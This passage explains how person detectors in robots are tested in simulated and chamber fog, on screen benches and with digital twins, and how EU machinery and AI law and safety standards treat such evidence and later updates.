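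The simulated fog follows a law about a century old, named after Koschmieder. The share of light t that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is:

t = exp(−β · d), where β = −ln(0.05) / V

The new brightness L of each pixel mixes its brightness in clear air, L₀, with the brightness of the fog, Lₛ:

L = L₀ · t + Lₛ · (1 − t)

The researchers took d from a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views, and set Lₛ to the average of the brightest tenth of the pixels. Since every object at the same distance gets the same amount of fog, t is also the share of contrast that remains between a person and something right behind them:

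| Distance to the person | Visibility 10 m | Visibility 23 m | Visibility 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 22% | 52% | 93% |
| 7.8 m | 10% | 36% | 89% |
| 15 m | 1% | 14% | 80% |

The strawberry robot with a half-second delay has to detect people at 7.8 m. Fog with a visibility of 200 m would hinder a driver, but it removes only a tenth of the contrast at 7.8 m. The very dense fog in the chamber is therefore the right kind for testing slow robots.

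The formula needs accurate distances. If the stereo camera places a person at 10 m instead of 8 m, the calculated contrast remaining in dense fog is 5% instead of 9%. The formula also assumes equally thick fog everywhere, and it makes objects paler without blurring them. It leaves out the effect of a robot's own lamps lighting up the droplets in front of the robot, which matters at night. The comparison uses daytime images, so it can't measure that error.

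Unlike Pettersen and Zhu's percentages, a visibility of 23 m is something that anyone with a visibility meter can look for.

### A disagreement of less than 10%

The researchers compared the two kinds of fog by running YOLOv3, an older but very common detector, on both sets of images. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which, like mean average precision, covers a range of confidence thresholds. Results from real and simulated data differed by less than 10% across everything they examined.

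This is a good result for a formula that leaves out so much. It suggests that, at least in daylight, a tester can use simulated fog to rank fog densities and pick the ones worth trying in a chamber.

An error of 10% is far too large for setting a safety threshold. The strawberry robot was allowed to miss only one encounter in 2,000, and an error of one percentage point in the miss rate would be 20 times that allowance. A detector can also have the same AUC on two sets of images but do worse on one of them at the threshold the robot uses.

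Equal scores can also hide opposite errors. Suppose the detector finds 80 of 100 people in the chamber and 80 of 100 in the simulated fog, but ten of those it finds in the simulation are people it missed in the chamber. The scores match despite ten false passes. Because every pedestrian walked the same route in clear air and in fog, the researchers could compare results for each outfit and each part of the route, which would be more informative than comparing totals.

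The repeated walks help to judge how much of the 10% is due to the formula. If the score differs by 4% between two walks in the same artificial fog, a 5% difference between artificial and simulated fog is little evidence of a fault. But if the repeated walks differ by only 0.5%, most of the 5% is due to the simulation.

The database also contains no natural fog. The chamber's operators calibrate its droplet sizes, but the study shows only that simulated fog resembles chamber fog. Outdoor fog drifts, and the background behind a person may be an open field instead of a greenhouse wall. The team could record natural fog with a fixed camera and a visibility meter beside a path, though they would have to wait for foggy mornings. Rain would need a separate comparison because this one covers only fog.

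The study also criticises the existing standard for testing cars' emergency braking, which uses one certified dummy, always the same size and in the same clothing, in clear weather. The chamber is clearly better here, because a test with 100 outfits can show how many are needed before the score stabilises.

### Putting a real camera in front of a screen

LNE has two test benches that fit between pure simulation and the chamber. LEIA 1 is entirely virtual, with a 3D copy of the PAVIN street, animated pedestrians and a model of the camera that filmed the real pedestrians. Since the simulator has the exact position of each pedestrian, it draws the correct boxes automatically, whereas Cerema's staff had to label the real images by hand.

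The copy leaves out the greenhouse's transparent roof because the simulator can't handle it. Reflected light doesn't look realistic, and some textures are poor. Regnier and colleagues also warn that the bench may produce fewer images than the physical tests did.

In LEIA 2, a real camera films a screen on which LNE shows recordings or simulated scenes. The camera's lens and sensor add their own defects, so nobody has to model them, and any simulator can supply the images.

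Showing the same street in so many ways lets testers trace a disagreement to its cause. Regnier and colleagues planned matching sets of images, which allow comparisons like these:

| Comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| First and second walk in the same artificial fog | Variation between runs |
| Fog formula on clear images and artificial fog | Errors in the formula |
| Clear recording and the same recording filmed from the screen | Effects of the screen and of filming twice |
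| Simulated street and recorded street, both filmed from the screen | Errors in the 3D scene and the virtual people |

If the detector's recall fell from 0.90 on the clear recording to 0.80 when the camera filmed that recording from the screen, a low score for simulated people on that screen would be partly due to the bench.

A screen suits a robot with a single camera better than a robot that measures depth. A stereo camera in front of a screen measures the distance to the screen, so a virtual child 5 m away and one 2 m away appear equally close. The ceiling cameras in the Munich laboratory, which record depth as well as colour, would need a different test bench. The screen also can't reproduce the full brightness of a low sun.

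PRISSMA's partners at the research institute Inria also planned to drive a real, automated Renault Zoe on a closed test site while inserting virtual obstacles into the input to its perception software. A robot could similarly brake on a real floor for a virtual child, with nobody at risk. However, if the virtual child enters the system after the camera, the test covers the robot's reaction but not its detection of the child.

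### Scoring a scene by how much five detectors disagree

A simulator is most useful for combinations of conditions that a chamber can't easily produce. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested many of these in CARLA, a simulator commonly used for automated driving (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). Their target was a stop sign rather than a person.

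A simulated car approaches the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and five detectors each output a confidence that the sign is there. The researchers set any confidence below 0.20 to zero, then calculate the mean of the five values and their standard deviation, which measures how much the detectors disagree. The scene passes if the mean reaches 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance and doesn't fall below 0.75 after that.

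The stopping distance in metres depends on the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f of the road:

stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

With a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is 25.55 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on a wet road (f = 0.25). The study uses the dry value in every simulation, including those with heavy rain, so a rainy scene can pass even though the car would not stop before the sign.

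The first set of experiments varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction, using three values for each. With four degrees of obstruction, this gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with more extreme weather and signs that people had altered or partly covered. Fog and a low sun impaired detection most, because both reduce light or contrast. Obstruction delayed detection, and combinations of factors were worse than single factors.

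Detection could come too late even in clear weather. In one scene, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, and the mean confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance. It passed 0.75 only at 13.55 m from the sign. The car covers 13.4 m in its one-second reaction time, so it would reach the sign at almost full speed.

Confidence also didn't always rise as the car got closer. At night in the rain, mean confidence rose to 0.68 at about 17 m, then fell to 0.55 three metres closer. A robot that brakes only while it has a detection would risk releasing the brakes too early here. A simple remedy is to keep braking for a set time after any detection.

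The grid of scenarios is systematic but coarse, with only three values per factor. Ten values per factor would make 400,000 scenarios, so the researchers suggest random sampling or a guided search for future work. The share of scenarios that fail isn't a failure rate for real roads. CARLA sets fog as a percentage, which makes the same fog hard to reproduce in a chamber.

### Detectors that agree and are all wrong

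Disagreement is an attractive score because it needs no correct answers. If one detector marks a person and another doesn't, something is wrong with at least one of them, and the tester can pick out that image without labelling the rest. The trouble starts when the detectors agree. This invented example shows how five confidences turn into the two numbers:

| Confidences of the five detectors | Mean | Standard deviation |
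|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0, 0 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation is zero when all five find the object, but also when all five miss it, so a tester who searches only for disagreement would overlook this worst case. Vassilev's team therefore treat a low mean with a low standard deviation as indicating that the whole group has failed. But this works only if the tester already knows that a sign or a person is there, because the same two values are correct for an empty street.

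The five detectors are likely to share failures, because all of them learned from COCO, a general photo collection, and two are versions of one design with different components. They also receive the same image, so if fog or darkness has removed the object from it, adding a sixth detector won't help.

The mean can hide a failure of the one detector that the robot uses. In the table's second row, the scene passes with 0.76 although one detector found nothing, and a robot with that detector would drive on. To test a safety function, the tester needs the result of the installed detector, and the other four are useful mainly for finding difficult scenes.

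### Two drives with a real car

Vassilev and colleagues checked their simulations with two drives in a real car. A human drove, and another person stood partly in front of the stop sign.

At 10 mph, the mean confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 m and mostly stayed there until the car was 12 m away. At about 10 m, it suddenly dropped from 0.85 to 0.15. It had recovered by 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 m, and the mean did not reach 0.75 until about 13 m. By the study's formula, an automated car that reacted at that point would still be travelling at about 36 km/h when it reached the sign.

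Both kinds of failure seen in the simulator, sudden drops and unanimous misses, also happen with a real camera. Two drives can support little more than that. Neither drive had real or simulated fog, so they don't confirm that fog and low sun are the main factors. They also can't show whether speed explains the difference between the two drives, because the driver did only one run at each speed and slowed down during the first, and the person may have hidden more of the sign in one run than in the other.

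The researchers call this validation qualitative, but they also conclude that the simulations accurately reflect real-world perception, which is more than the evidence supports. CARLA's images aren't photorealistic and, as the researchers point out, stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's images would blur. A stronger check would be to rebuild 30 simulated scenes that passed and 30 that failed on a track and count the false passes, as with the LeoRover.

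The study also provides little evidence about how well detectors find people, although in a frame taken at 9 m during the slower drive, the software draws a box around the person hiding the sign.

### Calibrating a robot's digital twin

A small robot's movement is easier to measure than a street in fog, so it is a good example of how calibration works. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration and Cross-Domain Trajectory Validation*, Villagomez Alfaro, Rivera Chavez and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin (a virtual copy tuned to match a particular machine) of a low-cost wheeled robot called Jackson.

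They first measured the installed wheels with a tape measure and found a radius of 33 mm, although the seller had given it as 34 mm. They then drove the robot along the floor and compared the distance it travelled with the readings from its wheel sensors, which count pulses as the wheels turn. Based on this comparison, they changed the setting from 652 pulses per turn to 621. With the old setting and the measured radius, the robot would have underestimated every metre by about 5 cm.

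In the version of the twin tuned to match the robot's position estimates, the virtual wheels have an effective radius of 31.65 mm and are 21.0 cm apart, although the real wheels are 19.8 cm apart. These values compensate for how the simulator handles contact between wheel and floor, so they are acceptable as settings but are not accurate measurements of the robot. They may stop working on another floor or with a heavier load.

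The researchers planned ten real and ten simulated runs on each of three courses: a square with sides of 1 m, a figure of eight and a maze with obstacles. To compare the two paths at K matching moments, they used the root-mean-square distance between the virtual position p_sim and the real position p_real:

deviation = √[ (1/K) × Σ ‖p_sim − p_real‖² ]

The real position is the least reliable part of this formula, because without an external tracking system it has to come from the robot's own estimate. On the square and the figure of eight, that estimate was very consistent from run to run but put the robot closer to its starting point than it really was. For the figure of eight, the researchers discovered this by measuring from a mark on the floor. A comparison based only on the robot's log would have given the twin a better score for reproducing the robot's mistake. ARPA 4 avoids this problem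 with its laser tracker.

In the maze, where a laser scanner corrected the position, both the real and the virtual robot reached the goal every time without a collision. Because neither failed, these runs can't show whether the twin would have predicted a failure. Ten successful real runs are also weak evidence of reliability, as in COVR's test. The maze runs used a different configuration of the twin, with the measured wheel dimensions and stronger damping in the wheel drives, so they don't test the settings the team had tuned for the other courses.

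The extra trials in which the researchers deliberately made the twin slightly wrong are more useful for a safety case. They changed the damping by 10% in either direction, for example, and also altered the wheel geometry, the floor, the obstacles and the laser scanner, with 15 runs for each condition. Such trials show which simulator errors make a practical difference to the robot's clearance from obstacles, so a manufacturer can spend its time measuring those.

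Jackson carries two cameras, but the researchers used neither in their measurements. The twin may therefore predict where the robot will drive but not whether it would detect a person on the way. To use the twin to predict detection, a manufacturer would have to record the test charts with the real and virtual cameras, then run the person detector on real and simulated images of the same people, starting in clear air and adding fog of known visibility.

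## What European law and safety standards accept as evidence

Before selling a robot in the European Union, a manufacturer must show that it meets machinery law, and virtual and physical test results can be part of the evidence. One such robot could be a floor sweeper that stops when a neural network detects a person in its camera images. The manufacturer trains the network before sale, and the network does not change afterwards.

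The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. A robot that the manufacturer first supplies before that date falls under the directive, and dealers can go on selling it afterwards. Any robot first supplied from that date on has to meet the new rules, even if the model is the same.

### When an independent body must take part

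For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own design, writes the technical documentation and attaches the CE marking. An independent assessor, known as a notified body, must take part only for certain categories in the Regulation's Annex I. According to a European Parliament summary, there are six such categories, all in Part A of the annex. Two of them concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other systems built into a machine.

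The manufacturer can choose whether the notified body examines the design, approves the manufacturer's whole quality system or inspects each machine individually. If the learned system is built into a robot, the compulsory assessment covers only that system, not parts such as the wheels or battery.

Part B of the annex, which is less strict, includes protective devices designed to detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. (A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives products a legal presumption of conformity.) The existing standards for protective cameras don't cover neural networks that recognise people, so a supplier of a camera that uses one would probably need a notified body.

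| | Sold separately as a protective device | Built in by the robot's manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evolving | Notified body | Notified body, for that system only |
| Not self-evolving | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything | Manufacturer's own assessment |

How the sweeping robot must be assessed therefore depends on whether its frozen network counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can apparently approve its own detector, although a supplier selling the same network in a protective camera would need an outside assessor.

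### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), a standards-services firm, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also those that adjust their parameters only during training. Most machine learning systems in use learn only during training.

The wording favours the narrower reading. A frozen network's behaviour doesn't evolve, because the network always treats the same image the same way. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour after sale, which makes little sense for a network that can't change. The drafting history also supports the narrower reading, since the original proposal covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions and the legislators replaced this with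 the present wording.

The broader reading also has some support. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, describes the rules as covering AI modules that use "learning techniques" to ensure safety functions, without specifying when the learning takes place. One of the Regulation's grounds for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. That uncertainty is just as great for a frozen network, because nobody can tell from its parameters whether it will miss a crouching worker.

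A fully frozen network probably falls outside the category. The rule doesn't apply until January 2027, so the courts haven't settled the question, and a manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body before relying on this reading. The word "partially" could extend the category to some systems that look frozen. For example, if a robot keeps the same network but learns a new confidence threshold for each site, its safety function changes with experience.

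Manufacturers have good reason to freeze their networks. The Regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules, including changes during a learning phase, if they could lead to hazardous situations. Self-evolving systems must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

### What the stop function has to withstand

The robot has to meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, whoever does the assessment. Where appropriate to the risks, its control system must withstand intended and unintended outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Fog and a dirty lens are unintended influences. Wearing an adversarial pattern to sabotage the robot or make it hit the wearer would be a malicious attempt, but if someone wore the pattern to avoid street cameras, its effect on the robot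 would be unintended. Researchers have published so many of these patterns that a manufacturer would struggle to argue that they are unforeseeable.

Protective devices must also "remain fully effective or give a stop command". Taken literally, this means a camera that can't find people in dim light has to detect the problem and stop the robot. The detectors in *AegisBench* gave no warning of this, so a robot using them would need a separate light sensor.

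No person detector is fully effective, even in good light. If the state of the art can't achieve an objective, the Regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close to it as possible. This gives an assessor some room for judgement but no number to apply.

The Regulation sets minimum strengths for lifting equipment but no comparable figure for detecting people. As a general rule, a lifting rope must be able to hold five times its maximum working load, a chain four times and a textile sling seven times. A single legal minimum for detection would be hard to write because a miss rate depends on the people, the light and the distance, whereas a laboratory can measure a rope's strength by pulling it.

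For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documentation must describe the testing and validation processes where appropriate. It can include virtual tests, but the Regulation has no rule on how closely their results must agree with physical tests before an assessor accepts the virtual tests.

### The AI Act's Article 15

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses robustness more directly: Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from its surroundings, and backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to this.

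The cybersecurity requirements explicitly mention inputs designed to make a model fail, which would include a printed pattern, and also cover manipulated training data. But the article requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. It tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so its drafters knew that these were missing.

Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, left the article's wording unchanged but moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws covering products that are exempt from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add requirements reflecting Article 15 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation. It must do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules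 that the legislators have empowered it to adopt.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The entry-into-force date in the table comes from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The other dates come from the two regulations.

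| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

For up to 18 months, the Machinery Regulation may apply without its AI requirements. The robot must still be safe during this time, but the manufacturer has no specific legal duty to declare the detector's accuracy.

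The sweeping robot might not be subject to the new requirements even after August 2028. They will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a safety component counts as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen, built-in detector doesn't need assessment by a notified body, it probably isn't high-risk. The narrow reading of "self-evolving" would then exempt the most common kind of person detector from both third-party assessment and the AI requirements. The Commission could close this gap without new legislation by using its power to add categories to the Machinery Regulation's Annex I.

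Under the European Union's amendment, an AI system used only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the high-risk class just by calling the detector a convenience feature. A robot that relies on its bumper rather than the detector, like the one in the park trials, has to be safe when the camera misses someone, and the manufacturer should test it with the camera switched off.

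### Performance levels and miss rates

Engineers usually use ISO 13849-1 (2023), the main standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems, to show that a stop function is reliable enough. The standard has five performance levels, from a to e. The manufacturer determines the required level from how severe an injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm. The manufacturer then designs the hardware to meet that level, for instance with two channels that monitor each other.

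Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns of the table show what the upper limit of each range would mean if each missed person counted as a dangerous failure.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Highest miss rate with one encounter an hour | Highest miss rate with one encounter every 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% | 1.7% |
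| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.001% | 0.17% |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003% | 0.05% |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% | 0.017% |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 0.00001% | 0.0017% |

The Munich team's target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is the upper limit of level b. A miss rate of 0.04% would satisfy level c in a building where the robot meets somebody once in a week of continuous operation, but it would not satisfy even level a where the robot meets somebody every hour. A robustness score alone can't be converted into failures per hour, because it doesn't include how often the robot meets people. To show that a detector meets the limit for level d at one encounter an hour, testers would need about three million independent trials without a miss.

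Even with a known encounter rate, the conversion would misuse the standard. The failure rates in ISO 13849-1 describe random hardware failures, such as a broken camera or a faulty chip. The standard addresses design errors, including software errors, with rules for development and testing rather than a probability. If the network fails to detect someone in fog while the camera, computer and brakes work as designed, no hardware has failed. The electronics could therefore meet level d even if the detector missed a quarter of the people in front of it.

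Performance levels are still useful for such a robot because they show how likely the stop command is to work once the detector has found someone. The safety case also needs a limit on how often the detector misses people, and the robot has to meet both requirements.

### Standards for protective sensors

Sensor standards address whether the sensor detects a person at all. IEC 61496 covers light curtains, laser scanners and some cameras. It divides protective devices into types 2, 3 and 4, suitable for functions up to performance levels c, d and e respectively. Unlike ISO 13849-1, it also requires tests of detection capability with physical test pieces.

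If a light curtain's beams are close enough together, any opaque rod thicker than the stated resolution must block at least one of them, whatever the rod's colour or shape. A few test pieces can therefore represent every finger or arm. A learned person detector has no such guarantee, because it may detect one dummy and miss another of the same size in different clothes.

The camera parts of IEC 61496 cover two older techniques. One detects an object when it hides part of a known pattern, and the other uses stereo vision to measure whether something is in a protected zone. Neither has to recognise the object as a person. Approval would be far easier if a manufacturer used one of these for the safety function and kept the neural network for slowing down early or choosing a route. But the robot would then also stop for boxes and carts, losing productivity that learned detectors are supposed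 to preserve.

IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) fits the sweeping robot better. It covers sensors and combinations of sensors that the older standard doesn't, including sensors used outdoors. The manufacturer has to describe what the sensor detects, under which environmental conditions and how dependably. This description can include results for measured levels of fog or light. However, IEC TS 62998-1 is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity.

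ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to compensate for what those standards can't show, and no known combination of methods is enough for Class III. A person detector based on a deep network would normally have to qualify for Class II, and the additional methods could include robustness tests and a separate safety monitor. The document contains guidance but no binding requirements.

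None of these standards sets a minimum recall for a neural network in fog, in darkness or under attack, or a maximum false-pass rate for virtual tests. Neither does ISO 18497, the standard for farm machinery. The manufacturer has to propose both figures and justify them from its risk assessment, as in the calculation for the strawberry robot.

### How automated vehicles differ

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers type-approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers who use virtual tests as evidence to submit a credibility assessment. The assessment must cover what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces physical results, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain.

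The manufacturer must document the simulator's assumptions and limits, control its versions, and record where the input data came from. It must also check the software for errors, compare the simulator's output with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The approval authority reviews this evidence and can require physical tests of its own. The simulator comparisons in the French PRISSMA programme would fit well into this evidence.

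Even this regulation sets no universal limit for the difference between virtual and physical results. The manufacturer has to choose suitable measures and justify its tolerances. The regulation does give an overall figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for comparable transport services. Because this is a limit on harm, a developer would still have to derive the detector's permitted miss rate from it.

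These vehicle rules don't apply to a sweeping robot, but its manufacturer could voluntarily prepare the same kind of file. An assessor would then learn which physical runs support the simulator, how many virtual passes were false, and which conditions nobody has compared. That would be much more useful than a statement that the team has validated its simulator.

### Certified products and certified processes

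A company can also have its development process certified. Since 2021, LNE has offered a certificate that covers the design, development, evaluation and maintenance of AI systems. Such an audit can establish, for example, whether a company has a sound procedure for keeping test images separate from training images or for investigating failures after sale.

The certificate covers the company's procedures, not a particular detector. A team can follow every procedure and still produce a network that misses children, as long as it records that result correctly. A team without a certificate may also build an excellent detector. A buyer who sees "certified" should therefore ask whether somebody assessed this version of the product or only the procedures behind it.

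LNE's voluntary certificate can't replace the quality-system route in the Machinery Regulation, where a notified body also assesses how a manufacturer works. That route is a legal procedure for showing that particular machinery meets the safety requirements, and it leads to the CE marking. Process certification is most valuable for a manufacturer that retrains its network often, because a reliable procedure makes it more likely that someone will test each new version before it reaches customers.

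### What to retest after a change

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must keep series-produced machines in conformity and take account of design changes. If a notified body has approved the type, the manufacturer must report any change that might affect conformity and obtain additional approval for it. A routine software update can therefore require a new assessment.

Someone other than the manufacturer who changes a robot takes over the manufacturer's duties if the change is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes new protective measures necessary, such as a protective device that requires alterations to the safety control system. A cleaning company that retrains the detector's network on its own images can't tell whether it has made a substantial modification without testing the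 detector again.

The Regulation doesn't list the tests to repeat. The following is a reasonable minimum, based on how each change can affect detection or stopping.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | Recount of misses and false alarms from saved outputs; stopping tests |
| Retrained network | All virtual tests, with a new adversarial search; new physical runs to estimate the false-pass rate |
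| New camera, lens or mounting position | New recordings and virtual camera settings; all virtual tests; physical detection and stopping tests |
| Higher speed, heavier load or different brakes | Stopping tests; detection tests at the new required distance |
| Wider operating domain | Virtual and physical tests in the added conditions, alone and combined with the old ones |

A retrained network needs a new adversarial search because the earlier search targeted weaknesses in the previous network. Retraining may also change how well virtual results agree with physical ones, even if the simulator stays the same.

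If testers repeat the old tests after an update and compare only the totals, they can miss new failures. Suppose the old version found 9,950 of 10,000 people and the new one finds 9,970, but ten of the people it misses are ones the old version found. The miss rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.3%, yet if those ten are all kneeling, the update has made the robot more dangerous for people who kneel. Testers should look at these ten images individually and add physical trials with kneeling dummies before releasing the update.

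They also need to know which version each robot is running. The Regulation requires a robot to identify its installed safety software, and requires a log of the versions uploaded after sale to be available for five years after each upload. If the test reports use the same version numbers, an investigator can check after an accident whether anyone had tested the network that missed the person.
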